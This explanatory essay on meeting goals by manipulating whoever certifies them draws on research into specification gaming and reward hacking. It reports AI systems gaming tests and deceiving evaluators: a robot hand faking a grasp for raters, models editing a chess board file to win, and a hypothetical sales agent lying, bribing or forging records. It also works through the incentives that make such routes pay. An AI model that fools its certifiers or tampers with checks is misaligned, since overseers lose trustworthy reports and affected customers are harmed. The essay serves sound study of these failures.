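# Meeting a Goal by Manipulating Its Certifier: A Loophole in Goal Specification

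## What does it mean to satisfy a goal by influencing whoever certifies it?

Many goals depend on a verdict. A building counts as finished once an inspector approves it, and software counts as working once its test suite reports no failures. People write goals this way because what they want is often hard to define or slow to appear, whereas a verdict is definite and comes on a particular day. The person, group or program that gives the verdict is the *certifier*. The verdict, in whatever form the goal names (a signature, a score, a recorded pass), is the *certificate*. The *intended outcome* is the state of the world that the goal's author wanted the certificate to stand for, such as a building that stays up.

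Goals of this kind have a loophole. Someone can *manipulate the certifier*, which means obtaining the certificate by deceiving, pressuring, rewarding, choosing or altering the certifier, without achieving the intended outcome. Students and contractors used this loophole long before AI systems existed. It has become a research subject in artificial intelligence because developers train and test AI systems largely by scoring them, and many of the scores come from a judge.

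### A contract signed by 30 June

Take a firm that sells payroll software. It gives an AI agent (a language model that can send email, draft documents and update the sales database) the job of winning a hospital as a customer, and it writes the goal down as "contract signed by 30 June". The hospital's finance director is the certifier and the signature is the certificate. The intended outcome is a hospital that uses the software, pays for it and has no cause to regret it. The agent has at least five routes to the signature:

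- **Make the best offer.** The agent finds out what the hospital needs, describes the software accurately and prices it well.
- **Mislead the signatory.** The agent writes that the software handles night-shift supplements. It does not.
- **Pressure or pay the signatory.** The agent offers the director a paid speaking slot at the firm's conference, or hints that an embarrassing old invoice could reach the hospital's board.
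- **Find a laxer person with authority to sign.** A deputy may approve anything below a certain sum and rarely reads what arrives. The agent splits the contract into two halves that each fall under the limit.
- **Alter the record.** The agent opens the sales database and sets the contract's status to "signed".

Only the good offer reliably produces a customer, though the sales report on 1 July looks the same in all five cases. The misled director discovers the truth at the first payroll run that includes a night shift, and the firm then has a dispute instead of a customer. The cases of payment and the careless deputy are less clear. The software may happen to suit the hospital, which would give the firm a real customer by luck, but the signature no longer indicates whether it does. The deputy's case is also awkward because the agent may never have lied. The altered record produces no customer.

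### From the world to the record

Five stages link the hospital's needs to that sales report, each depending on the one before. The *world* is what the software does, what it costs and how well it fits the hospital. Some of this reaches the director as *evidence*, such as emails, a demonstration or a price list. The director uses the evidence to form a *belief* about the offer, which leads to a *verdict* to sign or decline. Someone then enters the verdict in a *record*, which the firm reads to learn whether it has met its goal. Each route enters at a different stage.

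| Stage | Route that enters there | What the route leaves as it was |
|---|---|---|
| World | Making the best offer | Nothing: better terms change every later stage |
| Evidence | Misleading the signatory | The software and its price |
| Belief | Finding a laxer signatory | The software, and everything anyone has written about it |
| Verdict | Pressuring or paying the signatory | The software, the evidence and the director's private opinion |
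| Record | Altering the database | Everything else, including a refusal |

Putting the laxer signatory at the belief stage is slightly arbitrary, since a new person brings new standards as well as new opinions. The stage of each other case affects how someone could find out afterwards what happened. A deceived director will sincerely say that the software handles night shifts. A bribed director knows it doesn't, so a frank conversation might reveal the truth. A phone call to the hospital is enough to expose the forged database entry.

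### Specification gaming, reward hacking and reward tampering

Researchers already have several overlapping names for neighbouring problems. The broadest is *specification gaming*, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind defined in *Specification gaming* (2020) as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, designers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and a numerical reward makes well-scoring behaviour more frequent, and they tied the reward to the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over, which raised its bottom face without putting the block on the blue one.

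Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 such cases by then. They add that the flip is a failure for somebody who wants stacked blocks, but somebody testing a learning algorithm might be pleased that it found an efficient way to earn the reward exactly as specified.

*Reward hacking* is specification gaming where the objective is a reward or score: the score rises and the true aim does not. (Many writers, among them Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes from AI researchers, use the two names for one thing.) Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It compares two reward functions, say a proxy $R_1$ that the developer can measure and a true reward $R_2$. Write $\pi$ for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the total reward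 the policy earns on average under each function. The pair is *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Some change of behaviour, in other words, counts as an improvement on one scale and as a loss on the other.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values the rooms equally, so the true reward is 1 for each clean room, but the instruction mentions only the attic, so the proxy gives 1 for the attic and 0 for anything else. A robot that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen gets a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, the proxy reward rises to 1 while the true reward falls to 1. An instruction to clean the attic and the bedroom would have been safe, because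 it leaves out only one room, and neglecting one room can't turn a gain on the proxy into a true loss.

That safe case is fragile, though. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may use any policy, including ones that choose at random, two reward functions can be unhackable only when one of them is constant, and a constant reward is useless as a target. With a finite set of policies, non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist. They call their definition conservative because it counts a pair as hackable if some change of policy could raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one, even if training would never make that change.

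The signature goal is hackable. Suppose, with invented figures, that honest selling wins the signature 60% of the time and each hospital won honestly is worth 10 to the firm. Misleading claims win it 90% of the time, but each hospital won that way costs the firm 2 in refunds. Switching from honest selling to misleading claims then raises the proxy, the chance of a signature, from 0.6 to 0.9 and lowers the true value, the firm's expected gain, from 6 to −1.8.

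*Reward tampering* means changing the process that produces the reward, including the feedback or information on which it rests. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, set it against *reward gaming*, in which the agent exploits a mistake in that process and leaves the process alone. An agent ordinarily acts on reality so that reality fits the objective, and a tampering agent alters the objective until it fits reality. They divide tampering by what the agent alters:

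- **The reward function.** The agent hacks the program that computes its reward. The sales agent would be doing this if it edited its own goal so that a contract counts once sent.
- **The feedback.** Where a user keeps correcting the reward function, the agent stops the user from giving feedback, or manipulates the user into feedback that raises the reward and does the user no good. Paying the director belongs here.
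- **The inputs.** The agent glues a picture in front of its camera, and the reward function registers a finished task. A false claim about night shifts does the same to the director.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate this in a toy grid world where an agent moves diamonds and rocks to a goal area, earning +1 for each diamond there and −1 for each rock. In one version, the agent can get its feedback from an expert or from a fool, who plays the role of the careless deputy and rates each object at +1. If the agent has delivered one diamond and two rocks, its score is 1 − 2 = −1 under the intended values but 3 under the fool's.

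Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and call the distinction between gaming and tampering somewhat imprecise, since a reward function could in principle penalise every kind of tampering, so long as the effects show up in the states it scores. Manipulating a certifier can be either. Bribery is tampering because it alters the process that yields the verdict, while an agent that merely learns which phrases the director likes, and uses them to sell poor software, is gaming because it leaves that process unchanged.

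### What changes when the target is a judge

In most specification gaming, the agent exploits something inert, such as a gap in the wording or a bug. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents that work with software tools, includes examples of both. An agent may find the answer to its task in nearby material that the designers never meant it to use. Or it may submit a minimal file with the content missing and pass a shallow format check. That check ran exactly as written, and its author can write a stricter one.

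A judge gives the agent more ways to influence the result. It forms beliefs from evidence, some of which the agent often supplies. A human judge also has interests, worries and perhaps a colleague with the same authority to sign. None of these is a flaw in the wording of the goal. The firm could rewrite its target as "contract signed by the finance director in person, after a full demonstration", and the misleading email would work as well as before.

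Who notices the trick probably matters even more. In a well-known case from 2016, an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% higher than human players. Anyone who watches the recording sees within seconds that the boat isn't racing. Letting a person's judgement set the reward could therefore catch this trick, but as Dharna and colleagues observe, training can then shape what the person sees, so that someone who would have caught the boat sees a success instead.

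Krakovna and colleagues trace the problem to an assumption that designers rarely state, that an agent's actions cannot affect the specification of its task. This holds in a sealed simulator, but elsewhere a specification always exists in some physical form, and one form they list is "preferences stored in the head of a human". Their example is a system that gives drivers directions. It can satisfy its users by finding them good routes or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach, and it receives a high reward either way.

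Recent taxonomies treat the judge as a separate category. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, sorts reward hacking by what the model exploits: surface features that happen to go with high scores, shortcuts that skip the real reasoning, the evaluator, and the surrounding environment of tools, logs and tests. It describes the four as an escalation that comes with growing capability. The third category only roughly matches manipulating the certifier. The survey puts sycophancy, telling people what they already believe, under surface features, although it works directly on the human rater. It puts an agent that rewrites the tests it has to pass under environment, although the tests are its certifier. Sorting by whose verdict the agent has corrupted would group these cases together.

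When the certifier is a program, it can be hard to tell whether a goal was met through a flaw in the standard or by influencing the certifier. One test is whether the verdict is wrong by the certifier's own standard. The empty file met the format check's standard, so the fault lay in the standard. The software did not meet the director's standard, which included night-shift pay, yet the director approved it, so someone had influenced the director. The test sorts most cases, but it is imperfect because the careless deputy faithfully applied a low standard.

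### Human raters, reward models and AI judges

Three kinds of certifier matter most in current AI training. The oldest is the human rater. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. Today's version grew out of a 2017 project by OpenAI and DeepMind. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the hand-written reward with the choices of people who had no special expertise. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes the process. The agent starts by acting at random. Every so often, a person sees two short video clips of its behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. The program fits a reward function to the person's choices so far, and reinforcement learning trains the agent on that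 function. The program then shows the person the pairs it is least certain about. A simulated figure learned a backflip this way from around 900 choices, which took less than an hour of one person's time, while the agent accumulated about 70 hours of experience.

With an hour of judging for 70 hours of behaviour, the person certified very little of it directly. The fitted function certified the rest. Researchers now call such a function a *reward model*, a model trained to predict human ratings and used as a less expensive substitute for the human certifier. For a language model, people rank alternative answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to score any text in line with the rankings. Developers then train the language model to raise its score, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The reward model can go wrong by itself. A team at OpenAI once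 trained a language model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment, and every story it wrote, whatever the opening, turned into a wedding party. The raters had presumably liked weddings, but it is much less likely that any of them wanted every story to end in one.

A human judge can also be fooled, and the same 2017 project produced what is probably the first recorded case. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object while a person judged it through a single camera. The hand moved between the camera and the object and hovered there, so that on the screen it appeared to be holding the object. The researchers addressed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the raters judge depth.

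This was a toy simulation from nine years ago, and nothing in it planned to deceive anyone. Human evaluators preferred clips that looked like a grasp, so the reward model learned to score the look of a grasp, and training strengthened whatever movement produced it. How often current AI agents do something similar is a separate question, with much newer evidence. There are also older cases in which the certifier was a program. Dharna and colleagues recall a 2001 experiment on self-copying computer programs in which the designers tried to block every mutation that sped up copying. They ran each mutant in an isolated test environment and discarded it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to stop copying whenever they met inputs found only in the test.

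Both the hand and the self-copying programs entered at the evidence stage, and that stage now has its own mathematics. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a person who never sees what the agent did, written $s$, and sees only an observation $o$ of it, such as a log or a video. The person holds a belief $B(s \mid o)$ about what probably happened, and so expects a certain return, $\mathbb{E}_B[G \mid o]$, where $G$ is the true value of the behaviour. Shown two observations, the person prefers the first with probability

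$$P(o \succ o') = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\mathbb{E}_B[G \mid o] - \mathbb{E}_B[G \mid o'])\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the option that looks better. Where the same behaviour always produces the same observation, ordinary RLHF on such choices recovers the return as it looks to the person, $G_{\text{obs}}$, in place of $G$. The excess of $G_{\text{obs}}$ over $G$, where there is one, is the *overestimation error*. When a policy looks better than it is because it has raised this error, Lang and colleagues speak of *deceptive inflation*.

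In their example, an assistant installing software can send error messages to a place where nobody sees them. With made-up numbers, a failed installation is worth −5 and an untouched system is worth 0. If the error message shows, the person knows the score is −5. If no error message appears, the person thinks it 80% likely that the assistant did nothing and 20% likely that it hid a failure, and so expects 0.2 × (−5) = −1. Hiding the message raises the person's estimate by 4 points, although the computer is just as broken. This happens even though the person reasons sensibly and allows for a cover-up.

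The model covers only part of the chain. It has one evaluator with fixed values, whose stated preference follows from belief, apart from some noise. It leaves out bribing the evaluator, replacing them with a laxer one, and editing the ratings afterwards. Lang and colleagues also assume that observations depend only on the state of the world, which excludes AI systems that report on their own work. They give the example of a system that manages a person's assets and falsely assures them that the assets are growing.

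An *AI judge* is a language model that grades the output of another model. Developers use AI judges to evaluate finished systems and to supply the training signal, because human ratings are expensive and slow to collect. Wang and colleagues note that training on a judge's ratings aims at one model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots. The judge reads text that the judged model writes, so the judged model can directly influence the evidence. Dharna and colleagues describe a system called ACES, in which one language model wrote programming puzzles meant to exercise particular skills and a second labelled the skills each puzzle required. In one experiment, the writing model began to open its code with a comment claiming that the puzzle needed, for instance, tree traversal, when the script was simple and needed nothing of the kind. The labelling model copied the claim, and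 the archive filled with what looked like a wide range of sophisticated problems. This continued until the researchers removed the descriptions and gave the labelling model only the code.

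## When is persuading the certifier a loophole, and when is it the task?

The labelling model in ACES was wrong about those puzzles, since a script that needs no tree traversal still doesn't need it when a label lists it. Many certificates likewise concern facts that the certifier's opinion can't change. If a program has a bug, persuading a code reviewer to approve it doesn't remove the bug. A software contract with a hospital is different because it exists only if someone with authority, such as the finance director, signs it, however well the software would suit the hospital. An agent seeking that contract is therefore doing its job when it persuades the director to sign.

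### Verdicts that make their own facts

In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), the philosopher John Searle classifies utterances partly by whether the words have to match the world or the world has to match the words. A statement is false if it doesn't match the world as it already is. A *declaration*, such as "You're fired", "I appoint you chairman" or "War is hereby declared", changes the world to match the words. This nearly always requires an institution in which the speaker holds the right position. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle gives the rules behind many institutional facts the form "X counts as Y in C". For example, a signature counts as assent in a commercial agreement but not in an autograph book. These rules work only as long as people collectively accept them.

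Umpires and judges fall in between. When an umpire calls a runner out, the call is a claim about what happened at the base, and it also settles the matter for the game, even if the claim is false. Searle distinguishes such verdicts from declarations of war by noting that a judge or umpire can lie in giving a verdict, while someone declaring war can't lie in declaring it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, makes a similar point about the official scorer of a game. The scorer's ruling is final, but the scorer has a duty to apply a scoring rule that exists independently of the ruling, so a final ruling can still be mistaken. Hart contrasts this with an imaginary game, "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses, so the scorer can't get it wrong.

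It helps to ask whether the certifier could be mistaken. If so, the certificate is at least partly evidence, and persuading the certifier is a loophole even if the verdict is binding. The director may regret signing but can't be mistaken that signing makes a contract, so persuading the director can be the task itself.

That doesn't make every signature as good as every other, and a distinction in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999) explains why. A criminal trial is a case of *imperfect procedural justice* because there is an independent standard for the right result (convict the defendant only if guilty), but no procedure is sure to reach it. Gambling is a case of *pure procedural justice* because there is no separate standard for who ought to have the money, so whatever distribution results from a series of fair bets is fair. Rawls requires that the bets have an expected gain of zero,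 that people enter them voluntarily, and that nobody cheat. The players must also have actually made the bets, since a distribution isn't fair just because fair bets could have produced it.

That last condition also applies to the sales agent, which can't defend a forged signature by arguing, even correctly, that the director would have signed. When there is no independent standard for the right result, its legitimacy depends entirely on how people reached it, and the loophole also lies in that process.

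A certificate can create one fact and be evidence of another. The director's signature makes the contract, but it is only evidence that the hospital will be a satisfied customer, which is what the firm wanted. The "signed" entry in the sales database only reports the signature. Barry Smith pressed this distinction in *The Construction of Social Reality*, an exchange with Searle, where he accused Searle of confusing money with the computer record of money. Similarly, votes decide who wins an election and the official count reports the votes, so a candidate may try to persuade the voters but not the returning officer.

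### What spoils assent

Contract law limits how one party may get another's consent. California's Civil Code, for example, requires consent to be free. Under the current text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, apparent consent is not free if someone got it through duress, menace, fraud, undue influence or mistake.

Fraud is the most familiar of these. The email claiming that the software handles night-shift supplements would count if the agent, or whoever was behind it, knew the claim was false. Duress in the Code is narrower than in ordinary speech and centres on unlawful confinement. Menace covers threats of confinement, violence, or injury to someone's character. The law firm Severson describes a case in which a man paid a woman to stop her telling his wife about their affair and their child. He could ask a court to undo the payments, but not to award damages for his distress.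 The agent's hint about the embarrassing old invoice also falls under menace.

Undue influence is harder to identify, because it can occur without a lie or an unlawful threat. Roughly, it means taking unfair advantage of someone's trust, weakness or distress. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), a California teacher tried to withdraw his resignation. He said that the superintendent and his principal had come to his flat just after the police had arrested him, when he had not slept for 40 hours. By his account, they told him to resign at once, that there was no time to see a lawyer, and that otherwise the district would dismiss him and publicise the arrest. The appeal court held that he had not adequately claimed duress, menace or fraud, but it let him proceed with a claim of undue influence. Each of the two men's statements might have been acceptable if they had made it in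 an office the following week.

Two further rules matter for certificates in general. First, according to FindLaw, a flaw in consent counts only if the person would not otherwise have consented. If the director never read the sentence about night shifts, the lie in it does not affect the consent. Second, under section 1566 in Justia's *2010 California Code* (2010), consent that is not free is "not absolutely void", but the person who gave it may rescind (undo) the contract. A signature obtained by fraud therefore makes a contract that lasts until the signatory rescinds it. Under a section that the Supreme Court of California quoted in a dispute over an earthquake insurance settlement, the signatory must act promptly to rescind after discovering the facts, if by then free of the pressure and aware of the right to rescind.

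The list leaves out payment because someone who takes money to agree has usually agreed freely, and every sale involves paying someone to agree. The paid speaking slot is still wrong, because the director signs on the hospital's behalf and keeps the benefit. This kind of bribery wrongs the hospital much more than it wrongs the director.

Philosophers count more conduct as manipulation than the law does, and they disagree about what qualifies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) describes several rival accounts.

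One account holds that manipulation is *hidden influence*. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, its best-known defenders, mean influence that the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This fits deception and advertising that works below conscious attention. It doesn't fit nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure as well, since people commonly call these manipulative but they are hard not to notice.

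A rival account treats manipulation as *trickery*. In Noggle's 1996 version, the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms for them. The target might believe something false, as Othello does because of Iago, or feel guilt that the situation doesn't warrant. Unlike the hidden-influence account, this one covers cases where you know that someone is working on your guilt and still feel too much of it. But a teenager who asks for a phone forty times may be manipulating without tricking anyone. Some writers therefore treat manipulation as *pressure* that lies between rational persuasion and coercion, as when a patient takes a drug only because the doctor has made it clear that refusing would upset the doctor. Most who write about pressure say that it covers only some manipulation.

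Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, calls trickery the most influential account of manipulation but argues that it fails where it matters most. On his own view, the manipulator is careless, and influence is manipulative when the influencer disregards whether the method reveals any real reason to do the thing. This view is easier to apply to programs because it doesn't require a plan to mislead anyone. A system that sends whichever email gets the most signatures, without checking whether the emails are true, would count as manipulative.

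In law, fraud corresponds loosely to trickery and undue influence to pressure, while duress and menace go past manipulation into coercion. The match is imperfect because some pressure that philosophers argue about has little legal effect. For example, a court is unlikely to undo a contract because the salesman mentioned that he would lose his job without the order.

The careless deputy is hard to classify, since nobody has tricked or pressed the deputy. The closest example in the philosophical literature is Joel Rudinow's. A malingerer who wants a bed on a psychiatric ward fools a police officer into thinking he is suicidal. The officer takes him to the ward and asks for his admission. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him. The malingerer manipulates the officer's beliefs, but he gets the verdict he wants from the psychiatrist without changing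 hers, by arranging the situation so that she must give it.

### A chess win by editing the board

In a 2025 Palisade Research study, Bondarenko, Volk, Volkov and Ladish had language models play Stockfish, a chess engine much stronger than they were. The models could run commands on the computer that hosted the game. The researchers told them to win against a powerful engine, pointed out the program that ran the game and suggested that they look around before starting, but did not mention cheating. Some models stopped playing and rewrote the file that stored the position, giving themselves an overwhelming advantage that made Stockfish resign.

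OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 interfered with the game in this way without any prompting in "a substantial fraction of trials" (*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, 2026). OpenAI's o3 did so more often than o1-preview, and continued when the researchers removed the suggestion to look around. Under the standard instructions, o1, GPT-4o and two of Anthropic's Claude models never did. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried it only after the researchers told them normal play would not work.

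In chess, a resignation is enough to make the result a win, and in that respect the engine's resignation resembles the director's signature. Searle illustrates his formula with chess, where a certain move counts as check in the context of a game. The argument that followed the study was, in effect, about the context part of that formula.

One critic of the chess experiment argued that editing a game file is cheating in a tournament, or when you are showing a friend how good you are, but not in itself. A programmer might do it to test whether Stockfish resigns when it should, and a player might do it to practise finishing off won positions. The critic pointed out that the prompt didn't mention a tournament or a measurement of chess skill, and that no security barrier stopped the models from editing the files. The models had no background on the situation and faced an opponent they couldn't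 beat, so they could reasonably have taken the task for a lateral-thinking puzzle. The critic compared them to landscapers told to clear up "all that mess". You should worry about the landscapers if they demolish a white gazebo, but if they clear away your unlabelled sculpture made of twigs, that shows only that your instructions were bad.

The researchers conceded some ambiguity, but replied that nearly every game of chess has a well-defined set of rules, that the models know them, and that most of the models, given identical instructions, did not tamper with the board. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of newer systems, relies on the same kind of comparison and takes it as a sign of genuine signal that most of its test tasks have at least one model that rarely exploits them. These comparisons are decent evidence that the instructions did not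 compel the behaviour. They don't show that the models agreed about what the user wanted and differed only in whether they cared, since o3 may have read the same ambiguous sentence differently from o1. One of the researchers suggested asking the models, in several different ways, what they took the rules to be, which would help to separate the two explanations.

The bare fact that nobody forbade the edit seems a weak defence to me-

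- no instruction lists everything it rules out. The critic's point about context is stronger. The design also matters: as *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* points out, it sets honesty against reaching the goal, so it reveals what a model does when the two come apart and not how often they do.

### A market on its own creator

On Manifold, a prediction market site that uses play money, the person who creates a question also decides how it resolves. In the spring of 2025, during an online debate about whether AI might become superhumanly persuasive, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a market that someone would resolve NO unless an AI persuaded them to resolve it YES. The writer of Manifold's weekly newsletter set up a version with human persuaders as a benchmark and described it in *my brush with superhuman persuasion*.

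Under the terms, traders could use any method of persuasion except violence and other crimes. The creator would probably disclose any bribes, and promised "to try very hard to resolve this market NO". This is close to Hart's game of scorer's discretion. The answer was whatever the creator chose, and the only standard was the promise to resist, so a trader could predict the ruling or try to change it but could not say that it was incorrect.

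A couple of hundred people traded. Some threatened the creator with bad ratings, and the creator publicly refused to negotiate. Offers of play money failed too, since the creator had plenty. Others threatened to eat large amounts of meat to spite the vegans, and one threatened to cut off his toes. A trader called Tony sent long daily messages, partly written with AI, that alternated between hostile and conciliatory. The creator later met him at a forecasting meetup, found him pleasant, and learned that he had a side-bet with his son. On the last day, several traders pledged donations to charity. The creator went to bed early, woke to many notifications and resolved the market YES. The donations came to about $4,000, and the creator guessed that half of that would have been given anyway.

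This was not a loophole under the market's terms, which openly allowed bribery, but it was one relative to the market's purpose. The creator wanted to measure persuasive skill, and pledges measure something closer to how much money the traders have. A commenter objected that an experiment whose result anyone can buy for $4,000 reveals little about persuasion. The creator replied that the point was for people to persuade, and they had, but granted that a benchmark would not mean much if it came down to how much an AI can spend on bribes.

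### A test, and where it fails

Both cases suggest a test for any certificate, which is whether the person who set the goal would still accept it after learning how the agent got it. The firm would keep a signature that followed an honest demonstration, but probably not one that rested on the night-shift lie. Someone who wanted to know how well o3 plays chess would reject a win it got by editing files, but someone who had set it a lateral-thinking puzzle would accept the same win. With this test, the goal's author doesn't have to list every forbidden route in advance.

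This test gives bad answers in several situations. For example, a sales manager whose bonus depends on June signatures may be happy with a bribed one, and the test then misses the wrong done to the hospital. The law on rescission considers the signatory's view instead, and it is worth asking both the manager and the signatory.

The test also assumes that the agent has left the goal-setter's judgement alone. On Manifold, the goal-setter was also the certifier, knew about every tactic, and stood by the result. They may have done so because the persuasion was fair, or because it had changed their judgement. If an agent changes what the goal-setter cares about, it will pass the test because the goal-setter now approves of the result.

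Sometimes there is no single person to ask. The traders who held NO had relied on the creator's promise and had as much stake in the result as those who held YES. In the chess study, by contrast, the user who wanted to win was fictional, and the researchers who wrote the prompt wanted to see what the models would do.

Hindsight also distorts the answer. The firm may excuse the speaking slot if the bribed director happens to have bought software that suits the hospital, or decide that an honest demonstration was misleading if the software disappoints. It is better to ask the question before anyone knows how well the software has worked, while the agent's emails are still the only evidence.

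## Why would an optimiser work on the certifier instead of the task?

The firm would probably reject a signature that rested on the night-shift lie, but only once somebody had found out. The sales agent has to pick a route before then, and an agent with no aim except the signature will compare the routes by what they bring in and what they cost. Write $V$ for the value of the certificate to the agent, $p$ for a route's chance of producing it, $c$ for the route's cost in time and effort, $q$ for the chance that someone catches the agent, and $F$ for the penalty if they do. With $m$ for manipulation and $h$ for honest work, manipulation pays when

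$$p_m V - c_m - q_m F \;>\; p_h V - c_h - q_h F.$$

Honest work seldom brings a penalty, so the last term is usually close to zero.

### An easy hospital and a hard one

Suppose, with invented figures, that a signature is worth 100 to the agent. Lying to the director works 90% of the time, but the agent loses 5 whenever it lies and has a 20% risk of a penalty of 100. The expected value of lying is 90 − 5 − 20 = 65.

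At the first hospital, the software already does almost everything the staff need. Selling honestly succeeds 90% of the time and costs 10, so it is worth 80. Lying is worth 65, so the agent sells honestly. The second hospital depends on night-shift supplements, which the software can't calculate. To sell honestly there, the agent would have to find a workaround and talk the director through it, which costs 50 and succeeds 60% of the time, so honest selling is worth only 10. Lying is no easier, safer or more rewarding than at the first hospital and is still worth 65, but it is now the better option, so the agent lies.

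The firm also needs a larger expected penalty when the task is harder. At the first hospital, any expected penalty above 5 keeps the agent honest. At the second, it must exceed 75, so with a one-in-five chance of detection the penalty itself must exceed 375. A firm that sets its penalties by watching the agent handle easy customers will set them far too low for hard ones.

The example simplifies by treating the lie as unaffected by the task's difficulty. Hard work is often hard to check, which makes lying safer, but a director with unusual needs may ask for a demonstration.

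Several tests of AI agents have varied the difficulty while keeping the loophole fixed. The hard tasks in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* have two to ten times as much data as the standard versions, tighter time and memory limits and some decoys, but the same exploits. A typical honest solution took 23 tool calls on the hard tasks and 12 on the standard ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 used no exploits on the standard tasks, but their exploit rates on the hard ones were 1.8% and 1.2%. Models that already exploited the standard tasks showed larger increases.

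The effect also appears in games. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) added two ways to cheat, a hidden solution and a bug in the game's logic, to Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle, then made each game harder in five steps, for instance by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. Cheating rose steadily with difficulty across most of the five models and three games. Each combination had only ten runs, so the trend is more reliable than any single figure.

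The evidence from *BAITBENCH* (2026), a set of machine-learning tasks with shortcuts planted in the data, is more mixed. Judges classed the final solution as reward hacking in 57.1% of their decisions, and the rate fell as the datasets grew, because a larger dataset makes the honest pattern easier to find. But one task had no honest pattern to find, so comparing the effort of honest work and cheating predicts a lot of cheating there, and the rate was only 16.3%. This is partly because of how hacking was counted. Agents on that task often read the test answers, but judges were told not to count this as hacking if the submitted solution didn't use the answers and scored near chance.

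In all these tests the certifier was a program. The results don't show that the models compared the effort of cheating with the effort of doing the task, because an agent that tries the honest way first and looks for another when that fails would also cheat more on hard tasks.

### Grading rules that make honesty pay

The certifier can sometimes change the comparison by looking at more than one thing. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?*, consider a student with a fixed amount of effort to spend and marks to earn on a test and on homework. Studying helps with both. Cheating in the test helps only with the test, and copying answers from the internet helps only with the homework. Let an hour of studying add $s_T$ to the test and $s_W$ to the homework, and let an hour of the dishonest method add $d_T$ or $d_W$. If

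$$\frac{s_T}{d_T} + \frac{s_W}{d_W} < 1,$$

then the student can match the effect of an hour's study in less than an hour of cheating and copying, and has time left over. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that in this case no grading rule that rewards higher marks will make the student study. If the sum is 1 or more, some way of weighting the two marks will.

For example, suppose an hour of studying adds 2 to each mark and an hour of dishonesty adds 3 to one. Dishonesty raises either mark alone faster. But the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3, and if the two marks count equally, an hour of studying earns 4 points while an hour of dishonesty earns 3. The payroll firm could do the same by counting both the signature and the hospital's decision to renew a year later. Software that suits the hospital helps with both, whereas the night-shift lie helps only with the signature.

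Adding measures has limits, because some aspects of the work will always go unmeasured. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom about employees with several duties. Their agent divides limited effort among many aspects of quality. If the people it works for value aspect $i$ at $w_i$ and the evaluation rewards it at $r_i$, the agent behaves as if its weight on that aspect were

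$$\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i,$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives the agent. For an aspect that the evaluation misses, the first term disappears and only $(1-\lambda)w_i$ remains. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into an unmeasured aspect than those people would want, and generally puts in less.

They also conjecture, with only a partial proof, that a sufficiently capable agent will start putting effort into weakening the evaluation, for example by producing work that is harder to assess. They argue that real work has diminishing returns, so an agent with little capacity gains most by doing the work, while one with plenty of capacity has already made the large gains and gains more by weakening the check. Greater capability can therefore favour either option. A stronger sales agent could serve the difficult hospital honestly with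 less effort, but could also fool its director more easily.

### A child asks which career to pursue

So far the agent's goal has stayed the same. But some systems learn their goal from people while already pursuing it, and such a system may gain by influencing what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows when this can happen. In its example, a child who doesn't know whether to become a banker or a doctor will ask one parent and adopt the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier goal to satisfy, so its reward function, $R_B$, gives a reward of 10, while the doctor's, $R_D$, gives 1.

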